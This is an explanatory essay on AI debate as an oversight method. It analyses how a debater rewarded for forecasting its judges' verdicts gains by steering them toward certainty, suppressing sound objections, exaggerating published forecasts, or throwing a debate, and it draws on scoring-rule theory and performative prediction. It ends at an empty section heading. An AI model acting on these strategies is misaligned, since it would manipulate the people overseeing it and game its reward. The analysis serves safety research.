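# When AI debaters are paid both to persuade human judges and to predict their verdicts

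## What does it mean to pay an AI debater for predicting its judges?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, who decides which did better, and that decision is the reward both systems learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and first tried it on a task where they already knew the right answers.

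Some questions, especially contested moral ones, have no known answer. For those, a designer might reward a debater for predicting how the judges will eventually decide, rather than for winning. But because the debater also argues before the judges, it can be right either by working out what they will decide or by persuading them to decide as it predicted.

Suppose a panel of judges hears a debate on the motion "farming octopuses is wrong", and a week later each judge votes yes or no. A judge's vote is the verdict, y, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The debater, one of the AI systems arguing before the panel, also states a forecast, p, the probability it gives to a yes. The actual probability of a yes, given everything the judge has heard, is q. In this example, q would be 0.6 if the debater did not try to sway the judge.

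### The game as proposed in 2018

In the original game, both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following a plain instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because only one can win.

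Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow each reply. The method rests on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. They write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

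Their own evidence came from images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one committed to the true digit and the other to a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

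That percentage can be calculated because every image has a label. Later experiments also rely on labels. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes free-text debates in which the judges gave probabilities instead of just choosing a side, so that a judge who had learned little could express low confidence. With an answer key, an experimenter can check whether the judges who said 80% were right about 80% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures judge accuracy, and the earlier results it reviews are mixed. One experiment found that debate did not make judges more accurate, while another found that accuracy rose as the debaters got stronger. The paper also describes a problem called obfuscated arguments. The debater on the wrong side builds a chain of reasoning so long and tangled that the other side has no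 short reply, and someone had to know which side was wrong to notice the problem.

### A motion without an answer key

A debate about whether octopus farming is wrong will raise many factual questions, such as what an octopus can feel and how a farm would kill it, and experiments may settle some of them. But two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the farming is wrong, and no later observation will show that one of them made a mistake. This is a problem even if moral truths exist, because nobody has a list of them to grade a training run against.

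Irving and colleagues propose an experiment in which people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They concede that a reader could believe debate works for that question and still doubt that it works for complex moral ones. They ask whether arguments can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. To test this, they suggest picking a subject where people answering alone are prone to bias and seeing whether longer debates change the bias. That works where an experimenter can recognise the bias independently, but on the octopus motion, people dispute which judgments are biased. Rewarding debaters directly for honesty would not solve this either, since Irving and colleagues note that they have no prior definition of honesty.

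What remains is what people say. In the 2018 game the judge's decision is itself the reward, but a decision taken as the debate closes may mostly record who spoke better. A verdict given a week later has had time to settle. The judge has slept on it, perhaps read something, perhaps argued about it with a friend. (Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, which score a person's report by how it relates to other people's reports, are another route around the missing key and get a section of their own.)

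One reason to ask for a forecast of that later verdict is that it can be scored in a week, whereas a moral question may never get an answer that everyone accepts. A more interesting reason is that to forecast the vote well, a system has to know which arguments will still look sound after the judges have thought them over, and that is close to what one would want from an adviser on a moral question. The forecast is also a number, so a reader who sees 0.6 can tell that the panel will probably split, which a bare "the motion carries" would hide.

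A forecast of 0.6 is a claim about the judges. It can be accurate even when the judges are confused in a way they would later recognize, so paying for accurate forecasts doesn't make the panel an authority on octopuses.

Forecasting judges has a precedent in the 2018 proposal. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a separate model to predict the human reward and letting it judge most debates, with occasional checks in which a person and the model see the same debate. That model does not debate, so it never addresses the people whose decisions it predicts.

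### Scoring the forecast

A designer who wants honest forecasts needs a rule for scoring them. The usual choice is the Brier score, which in the form convenient here is

score = 1 − (p − y)²

If the debater says 0.6 and a judge votes yes, it scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the judge votes no, it scores 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With a whole panel, the designer takes the average over the judges. Four possible forecasts compare as follows when q is 0.6:

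| Forecast p | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The honest forecast comes out best, and two lines of algebra show that it always will:

expected score = q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²]

expected score = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

With q fixed, the debater can affect only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and lowers the score otherwise. Exaggerating from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.76 to 0.67 in the table. The middle term, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the vote is.

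Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau. His version adds up the squared errors over every possible class of weather, so for rain or no rain it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The score above is 1 minus half of his. In one of his examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts score 0.19 on his scale (0.905 on the scale used here), while a forecaster who says 30% every time scores 0.42 (0.79 here).

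He complained that older scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. A scoring scheme, he wrote, should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He did not need to consider whether forecasters might influence the outcome, because a forecast does not change whether it rains.

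Rules with this property are called proper. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) define a proper rule as one under which the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. If every other report has a lower expected score, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Hendrickson and Buehler generalised a result by the computer scientist John McCarthy, whose 1956 paper was about how to pay a weatherman. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the first problem was to motivate the weatherman to reveal "his actual subjective probabilities".

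All of this assumes that predictions do not influence the events they predict, which is easy to overlook when the example is weather. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, list McCarthy's paper among the sources of the theory and point out that prior work makes this assumption. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes much the same point. In the algebra above, the words "with q fixed" express the assumption.

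McCarthy's letter also discusses a contractor whose actions fully determine how a business turns out. McCarthy conjectured that the only way to make the contractor try as hard as an owner would is to sell him the business. In the letter, this problem is separate from that of the weatherman, who forecasts outcomes but doesn't produce them. A debater that forecasts its judges' verdict also helps produce it.

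### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it has a causal influence on its target, and they credit Perdomo and co-authors with bringing the idea into machine learning in 2020. Ordinary machine learning theory treats the data as coming from a fixed source, but in the 2020 framework the source depends on which model people deploy. For example, a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

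The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this worry in 1928. He argued that a forecast published with enough authority would alter the economic activity it described, and concluded that such forecasting was impossible. Perdomo (2025) concludes instead, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that the predictions that achieve this are often undesirable. If that is right, a record of accurate forecasts about the octopus panel gives little evidence of how the debater achieved that accuracy.

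Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a predictor to do well. It can learn, by fitting the world as it is, or steer, by shifting the world to where its predictions fit better. For a debater, learning amounts to anticipation, which moves p closer to q, while steering raises the score by changing q.

The debater can change q in two ways. The first is the argument channel, which is what it tells the panel about octopuses and what it leaves out, down to the image it ends on. The second is the forecast channel, which is open only if the judges see the forecast. A judge who reads that a capable AI system gives the motion a 90% chance may take the number as a hint about the right answer, or may resent it and vote the other way.

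Only the forecast channel is performative prediction in the strict sense, because there the prediction itself influences the verdict. Economists in the 1950s distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot. A designer can close the forecast channel completely by keeping the debater's forecast private until the votes are in. The argument channel stays open, because the system that made the forecast also argues to the judges. *Joint Scoring Rules* traces the AI safety literature on this subject to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke on oracle AIs, which only make predictions and so have only the forecast channel.

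Influence is sometimes desirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of a disease so that the disease can be prevented in time. Debate is also supposed to change minds. Suppose the debater tells the panel something true and relevant about octopuses that nobody had mentioned, q rises to 0.7, and the debater forecasts 0.7. The panel is better informed and the forecast is honest. But the debater's expected score would be the same if it had moved the panel to 0.7 with a misleading anecdote.

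### Winning, forecasting, or both

How much the two channels matter depends on what the designer rewards. If the reward is for winning, as in the 2018 game, a debater arguing for the motion gets 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Its expected reward is therefore q, which is 0.6 on the octopus panel. It gains by raising q and its opponent gains by lowering it, and neither needs to know its value. Basing the reward on the verdict a week later changes this slightly, because only persuasion that lasts the week is rewarded.

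The forecasting reward is 1 − (p − y)², whichever way the vote goes. A system that hears the debate, takes no part in it and keeps its forecast sealed is in the weatherman's position. An honest forecast of 0.6 earns it 0.76 on average, and no other forecast earns more. If the system also argues in the debate but its forecast stays sealed, properness still guarantees that it does best by reporting q truthfully, wherever q ends up. But the debater can now influence q, and so partly control the expected loss, q(1 − q), which the weatherman had to accept. This loss shrinks as the panel approaches unanimity in either direction (the next section calculates how many points that is worth).

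A designer can also pay for both by adding the forecast score to the reward for winning. An honest debater on the yes side of the octopus motion would then expect 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36. Moving the panel further towards yes would raise both parts of this debater's reward, because it makes a win more likely and the vote easier to predict. For its opponent, the two parts conflict at first. Lowering q from 0.6 improves the opponent's chance of winning, but it makes the vote harder to predict until q passes 0.5, and the expected forecast score does not return to 0.76 until q has fallen to 0.4.

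## How can a debater score better by changing the verdict it predicts?

With its forecast sealed, the debater can reach the judges only through its arguments. Its expected score is still

expected score = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

but q no longer stands still. Anticipation shrinks the first loss, (p − q)². To shrink the second, q(1 − q), the debater has to steer, which means arguing until q lies closer to 0 or to 1.

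The table gives five cases on the octopus motion. (All figures for this panel are arithmetic from the formulas, with no experiment behind them.)

| What the debater does | q | p | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Reads the panel correctly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Pushes the panel slightly | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.7725 |
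| Pushes it hard towards yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Pushes it hard towards no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A debater gains 0.01 by reading the panel correctly. Using its arguments to raise q to 0.9 and forecasting 0.9 gains another 0.15, fifteen times as much. Even a shift of five percentage points gains 0.0125, more than reading the panel correctly does.

The imbalance arises because the motion is contested. If a debater starts by guessing 0.5, anticipation can add (q − 0.5)² to its score and steering can then add up to q(1 − q). These two amounts always sum to 0.25. When q is 0.6, anticipation can add 0.01 and steering up to 0.24. On a motion that 95% of judges would support, the amounts are about 0.20 and 0.05. Steering can therefore add the most on questions that divide people, and the designer chose to score forecasts of verdicts because of those questions.

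A designer can reduce the gain from steering judges by asking for a separate forecast for each one. Suppose that of ten judges, six would each vote yes with probability 0.95 and four with probability 0.075. The average is still 0.6, and forecasting 0.6 for every judge still scores 0.76. A debater that knows which judges are which and forecasts each accurately scores about 0.94 without influencing anyone, so steering can add at most about 0.06. But a debater that knows each judge this well may also know which argument would persuade each one. In a simple market model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a firm's ability to personalise its predictions increases its power to steer people.

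### Learning, steering and calibration

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner derive their distinction between learning and steering from an identity that they call a tautology:

loss after deployment = loss under old conditions + (loss under new conditions − loss under old conditions)

The first term measures learning, and the bracket is negative when steering has helped. A sealed forecast can't shift the data by itself. But their formalism doesn't specify how deploying a model shifts the data, so the debater's arguments and forecast can together be treated as the model.

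The debater that pushes the panel to 0.9 and forecasts 0.9 has a loss of 0.09. Without the push, a forecast of 0.9 would have lost 0.33, so steering contributed −0.24. An honest forecast of 0.6 without the push would have lost 0.24. By this accounting, the debater got worse at learning by 0.09, and steering more than made up for it. In the table above, the same forecast counts as perfect anticipation, because the table compares p with q after the push. Anyone who cares what the judges would have concluded without the push should prefer Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version. Unfortunately, it needs the undisturbed q, which nobody can observe once the debater has spoken to the panel.

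An ordinary calibration check can't reveal steering, because it only compares predictions with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events it gives a 90% chance, about 90% happen. Suppose that over many similar panels, a debater that only anticipates the verdict predicts 60% yes votes, and about 60% of judges vote yes. If a debater that steers the judges predicts 90% and about 90% vote yes, both pass the check, and anyone comparing their scores would conclude that the steering debater is the better forecaster.

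Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, and they compare such models to echo chambers. A forecast of 0.6 on the undisturbed panel is stable, and so is a forecast of 0.9 on a panel pushed to 0.9, so retraining on more of the resulting verdicts would change neither forecast. The performatively optimal model is the one with the smallest loss once its effects on the world are counted. A debater with unlimited powers of persuasion would reach that optimum by making the panel unanimous and forecasting that result.

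The incentive to steer judges is limited by how far a debater can persuade them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as roughly the largest average change that a firm can cause in people's data by its choice of action. Under some regularity conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times this power. For the Brier score, the gain from moving the panel from q to q′ is (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 1), which is never larger than the shift. A debater that can't move its judges can gain only by anticipating their verdict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm in that position to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price. The strength of the incentive in practice therefore depends on how persuasive AI debaters are, which can't be worked out from the scoring formula alone.

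The forecast reward favours arguments that remove doubt, whether or not the doubt was warranted. Suppose the debater has found a sound consideration that nobody on the panel knows. If it would take the judges from 0.6 to 0.9, presenting it earns the debater 0.15. But if the panel already stands at 0.9 and a sound objection would bring it back to 0.6, raising the objection loses the debater 0.15. The debater then scores better by keeping quiet, even if the judges would have been grateful to hear the objection.

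### Other scoring rules

Using a different scoring rule doesn't stop a debater from scoring better by changing the verdict it predicts, at least when the score depends only on one forecast and one verdict.

If the probability of a yes is q, the expected score of any fixed forecast, say 0.7, is q times its score after a yes plus (1 − q) times its score after a no. Plotted against q, this is a straight line, and each forecast has its own line. Under a proper rule, the honest forecast maximizes expected score at every q, so an honest debater's expected score follows the highest line at each q. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. If the rule is strictly proper, each honest forecast has a higher expected score than all others at its own q, so the edge has no straight stretches.

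An honest forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 1 − q(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. The logarithmic score gives a different curve with a similar shape. Using natural logarithms, if the debater leaves the panel at 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of −0.693 and the honest forecast of 0.6 has one of −0.673, so anticipating the verdict gains 0.020. Pushing the panel to 0.9 and forecasting 0.9 raises the expected score to −0.325, a further gain of 0.348. The gain from pushing the panel is about 17 times the gain from anticipation, a slightly worse ratio than under the Brier score.

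*Joint Scoring Rules* states that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying distribution is more extreme. This is true of rules that treat yes and no alike, but it can fail for rules that don't. If a designer adds a bonus of 1 whenever the verdict is yes, the rule stays strictly proper, because the debater can't affect the bonus by changing its forecast p. But the low point of the expected-score curve moves from q = 0.5 to q = 0. A debater facing a panel with a 0.1 chance of voting yes would then lower its expected score by pushing the panel to a certain no, even though that would make the vote perfectly predictable.

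So the designer can choose where the low point lies. What the designer can't do is make the curve flat, since a curve with no straight stretches has at most one level point. At every other value of q the debater gains by pushing the panel one way or the other. (Whether a score that draws on further information could cancel the q(1 − q) term is a question for later.)

The same convexity causes trouble when advisers influence a decision and are then scored on predicting its outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* retells an example by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker, called the principal, wants a certain outcome and must choose between an option with a 50% chance of producing it and one with a 25% chance. The adviser is paid according to the logarithmic score. If it reports honestly, the principal picks the better option and the adviser expects −0.69. If it claims that the better option has only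 a 20% chance, the principal picks the worse one and the adviser expects −0.56. The false 20% goes undetected because the principal never tries the better option.

An adviser can score better by recommending a worse action, even when its forecast is honest. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and whose prediction is scored with a version of the Brier score. The best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action leads to one bad outcome for certain. An honest prediction earns 1/m on average after the good recommendation and 1 after the bad one, so with ten possible outcomes the expert earns ten times as much for bad advice. An octopus debater choosing between a speech that leaves the panel at 0.6 and one that takes it to 0.9 faces a similar choice, although the judges in that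 debate never see the forecast.

### Adding a reward for winning

A designer who pays for both winning and forecasting can give winning a weight w and the forecast score a weight k. For the debater on the yes side, with an honest forecast, the expected total is

total = w·q + k[1 − q(1 − q)]

and its slope, the rate at which the total rises as q rises, is

slope = w + k(2q − 1)

With a reward for winning alone, the slope is w everywhere, so a percentage point of support is worth the same whether the side is popular or not. The forecast score raises the slope above q = 0.5 and lowers it below. With w = 1 and k = 2, it looks like this:

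| q | From winning | From forecasting | Total | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 1.92 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.625 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 2.12 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 2.72 | 2.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

At q = 0.6, the yes side has 1.4 times as much incentive to persuade as it would if it were rewarded only for winning, and at q = 0.9 it has 2.6 times as much. The incentive is strongest when the judges are already close to agreement.

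Below q = 0.25, a debater's expected score falls as its chance of winning, q, rises. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has an expected score of 1.92, but if it makes sure it loses, its expected score is 2.00. It gains more from being able to predict the verdict with certainty than it loses by giving up its chance of winning.

The slope only describes small changes, and it understates the problem. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, since a debater can simply leave out its best argument. Suppose w = 1, k = 2 and q = 0.4. The slope is positive, so the debater raises its expected score by slightly improving its case. But its expected score is only 1.92, and it would get 2.00 by throwing the debate completely. To beat 2.00 by persuasion, it would have to raise q above 0.5. In general, small steps towards defeat raise the expected score when q is below (k − w)/2k, while a debater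 that can lose at will gains from doing so whenever q is below 1 − w/k. These thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5 in this example.

In the octopus debate, the debater arguing against the motion stands at 0.4. If it gives up, its total rises from 1.92 to 2.00 and its rival's rises from 2.12 to 3.00. Both sides therefore gain when the weaker one gives up, whereas the zero-sum rules of 2018 gave each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judges are worse off because they never hear the best case for the less popular view, which on a moral question may well be correct.

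Both thresholds fall to zero once w is at least k. A designer who still wants to combine the rewards can therefore avoid deliberate losing by giving winning at least as much weight as forecasting. Steering remains, but each debater always gains by persuading the judges that its side is right, as in ordinary debate, and has an extra incentive to do so once that side is ahead.

### Forecasters who can do harm

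Economists and computer scientists found a version of this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen and earn money if they are right. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give two examples in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may give someone a reason to commit one, and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may give an employee a reason to sabotage it.

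Shi and colleagues look for what they call principal-aligned mechanisms, where the principal is whoever runs the market and pays for the forecasts. A mechanism is principal-aligned if it never rewards a forecaster for an act that makes the principal worse off. The forecaster may still gain by changing the outcome, as long as the change doesn't hurt the principal. They characterise all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition.

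With only two outcomes, the condition is that the forecaster must earn at least as much from the outcome the principal prefers as from the other, whatever the forecast was. The plain Brier score fails this condition. Someone who has forecast a 10% chance of a successful launch scores 0.99 if the launch fails and 0.19 if it succeeds, and so has a good reason to sabotage it. Suppose the forecaster instead receives k times the Brier score, plus a bonus of w if the launch succeeds. If p is the forecast probability of success, success earns w + k(2p − 1) more than failure, which is never negative if w is at least k. This is the same threshold as for deliberate losing, because a debater that deliberately loses would be the saboteur if the principal wanted the yes side to win.

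*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a milder case, in which a software worker helps predict when a task will be finished and also controls how fast the work goes. Suppose a job will take either six or fourteen days at full speed, with equal probability, and the score is minus the squared error. An honest forecast of ten days is off by four days every time. A worker who forecasts fourteen days, and idles for eight whenever the job turns out to be short, is never wrong. A manager who shares in the score would gladly allow this.

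Bacon and colleagues prevent it by adding a time penalty to a proper score. The penalty has to be steep enough that finishing later never raises the worker's score, whatever the forecast. They require the same of the worker's and manager's combined score, which rules out collusion. They also note that their result follows from a generalised version of Shi and colleagues' theorem, given a suitable utility function for the company.

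Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism costs the principal on the order of n times as much as an unaligned one in the worst case. The tilted Brier score helps explain why. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues measure how strongly a rule rewards honest reporting by how much a forecaster can lose by always giving the same dummy report. Under the Brier score, the best dummy report is 0.5, which can lose up to 0.25. An incentive of size c therefore requires k = 4c, and alignment then requires a success bonus of at least 4c for each forecaster, or 4cn in total. A market can avoid this growth by paying each trader only for improving on the previous estimate, so that most of the payments cancel out. But a trader who lowers the estimate then profits if the project fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that advisers in a group shouldn't be able to profit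 when the principal's project goes badly.

For AI debaters the expense may not matter much, since reward points in training aren't money. But all of these remedies assume the principal knows which outcome is better, and that is a harder problem. A company knows it wants its product to launch and its software finished sooner. On the octopus motion, a designer who attached a bonus to yes would be rewarding the debater for campaigning against octopus farming. If the designer has no preference between the verdicts, the condition of Shi and colleagues is satisfied trivially, because no verdict makes the principal worse off. The plain Brier score then meets the condition but still rewards the debater for steering the judges. The harm in steering lies in how the judges reached their verdict, which neither p nor y records.

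One could try to reward the debater for something the designer does value, such as the judges' later satisfaction with how they decided. Oesterheld and Conitzer's main result suggests this approach. They find that an adviser has reason to give the best recommendation only under rules that amount to giving or selling it shares in the principal's project, which is close to what McCarthy conjectured about his contractor. But *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that this requires the principal to specify a utility function, and that it can fail when outcomes change that function or the principal's ability to report honestly. A debater that has persuaded the judges may also have changed how satisfied they will later say they are.

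## What changes when the judges see the forecast?

Once the judges can read the debater's forecast, it can influence their verdict, so q depends on p. Sociologists and economists studied this problem long before AI debaters existed, mostly in the context of banks and elections.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank, the Last National, which is solvent and well run in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton called a prophecy self-fulfilling when it begins as a false account of a situation and leads to behaviour that makes it true. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, since predicting its return doesn't alter its orbit. In a footnote he named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails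 because it changes how people behave.

Merton worried that the prophet can afterwards point to the failed bank as proof that he was right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition. At least some of the people involved must think their belief was a response to reality, when it created that reality. He also replaces Merton's "false" with "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different one would have produced a different outcome. The broader wording suits a moral motion better, because there may be no fact about what the panel thought of octopus farming before anyone spoke to it.

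Suppose the debater publishes a forecast of 0.9 and nine of ten judges vote yes. The judges probably believe they decided on the merits, and the debater looks like a good forecaster. To tell whether the forecast influenced the votes, we need to know how the judges would have voted if the published number had been 0.3. A designer could find out by showing randomly chosen numbers to different judges. Biggs describes experiments of this kind, including one in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular with other users. He treats such results as a lower bound on the effect of belief, because people in experiments expect to be duped.

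### Can a published forecast be correct?

Two papers of 1954 asked whether a forecast can come true even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections. Voters may respond to a published poll by joining the side that is ahead, which is the bandwagon effect, or by rallying to the side that is behind, which is the underdog effect. (Which of the two is normal is still in dispute, according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, and may depend on the country and the kind of election.)

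For example, an underdog response on the octopus panel has q = 0.6 when the forecast is sealed. When the judges can see the forecast, some resent being told what they will think, and q = 0.75 − 0.5p. If the debater publishes 0.6, which would have been correct in private, q drops to 0.45 and the forecast is wrong. If it publishes 0.5, q is 0.5 and the forecast is correct.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the argument that such a number exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps:

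1. Draw a square with the forecast p along the bottom and the resulting q up the side, both running from 0 to 1.
2. Draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. On this line q equals p, so it marks the forecasts that come true.
3. Mark the q that follows a forecast of 0. It can't be negative, so the mark is on or above the diagonal.
4. Mark the q that follows a forecast of 1. It can't exceed 1, so this mark is on or below the diagonal.
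5. Join the two marks without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal somewhere.

A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once its own influence is counted. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends the argument that such a forecast exists to many outcomes at once. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events lie in making a correct private prediction in the first place.

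That conclusion was too optimistic. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster can find the fixed point only by knowing people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they will believe it, so a correct public forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. An octopus debater would need to know how much the judges trust it, which may change with its record. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

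Palacio-Vera also separates people who do what they expect others to do ("trackers") from people who do the opposite ("hermits"). If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. This helps the forecaster but not anyone who wants to learn what a panel thinks, because the accuracy comes entirely from the announcement.

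Jumps in the response can also remove the fixed point. Suppose a panel has q = 0.9 when the forecast is below 0.5 and q = 0.1 otherwise. Then no single forecast equals the q it produces. Perdomo's solution is to let the forecaster choose at random. If it announces 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, the average forecast is 0.5, and on average half the verdicts are yes. A checker who looked only at the 0.49 forecasts would see that 90% of those verdicts were yes, so the method works only against tests too coarse to distinguish 0.49 from 0.51. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to pass a broad range of tests this way without knowing the response in advance, even if the response is discontinuous.

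### Why the honest forecast rarely scores best

Even when a correct forecast is available, the scoring rule may give the debater a higher score for a different one. Oesterheld and colleagues model this with a response function f, where q = f(p) on the octopus panel. They assume that the forecaster knows f and the designer doesn't. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, because the forecaster still believes it after announcing it.

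Suppose a sound argument has taken the panel from 0.6 to 0.7, and the judges then see the forecast and move 30% of the way towards it:

q = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7)

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this kind of response drift. The only fixed point is 0.7. Putting this q into the Brier score gives an expected score of 0.51 + 0.68p − 0.4p², which is highest at p = 0.85. (These figures, like the others for this panel, are arithmetic and not measurements.)

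| Forecast p | Resulting q | Loss from inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Loss from uncertainty, q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.670 | 0.0049 | 0.2211 | 0.774 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.790 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | 0.799 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.0441 | 0.1659 | 0.790 |

So the debater scores best by announcing 85%, although the true chance after the announcement is 74.5%. It would score just as well by claiming to be certain of a yes as by being honest.

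The reason is that a small exaggeration carries almost no penalty. If the debater raises its forecast from 0.70 to 0.71, q rises to 0.703. The score squares the error of 0.007, so the debater loses only 0.00005, but it gains about 0.0012 because the panel has become slightly easier to predict. Exaggerating further keeps raising the score until the forecast reaches 0.85, where the added penalty cancels the added gain. By then the debater has gained only 0.009 in total, but its forecast is more than ten percentage points too high.

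When the panel leans away from the forecast, the best-scoring debater understates its confidence. If the slope is −0.3 instead of 0.3, the debater announces about 0.66 when the true chance is about 0.71.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any such rule, and any fixed point other than complete certainty, they construct a response function that has no other fixed point and under which some inaccurate forecast scores better. They start with a panel that believes whatever it hears, so every forecast is accurate and the debater can pick whichever scores highest. They then add a slight pull towards the chosen fixed point. The debater's preferred forecast is no longer quite accurate, but it still scores better than the honest one if the pull is weak enough.

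These cases are not rare. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point is zero, again excluding forecasts of certainty. On a yes-or-no question, the two coincide only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the fixed point lies exactly where the expected-score curve is level, which for the Brier score is 0.5. Certainty is excluded because, if announcing 1.0 makes the panel unanimous, the forecast is honest and also earns a perfect score.

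Exaggeration of this sort at least leaves a trace. Over many similar panels, a checker would notice that "85%" meant about 75%, whereas a debater that moves the panel with its arguments can stay perfectly calibrated. But the trace can disappear when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, for readers who decide on the strength of it whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

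f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

and the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. Their expected Brier scores are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91, so if the AI sticks to honest forecasts, it scores the same for a bank that will probably survive as for one that will probably fail. If it is free to be inaccurate, its best forecast is that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.946, compared with about 0.922 for the best forecast on the calm side. Merton's rumour-monger had no scoring rule to encourage him.

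### How large the errors can get

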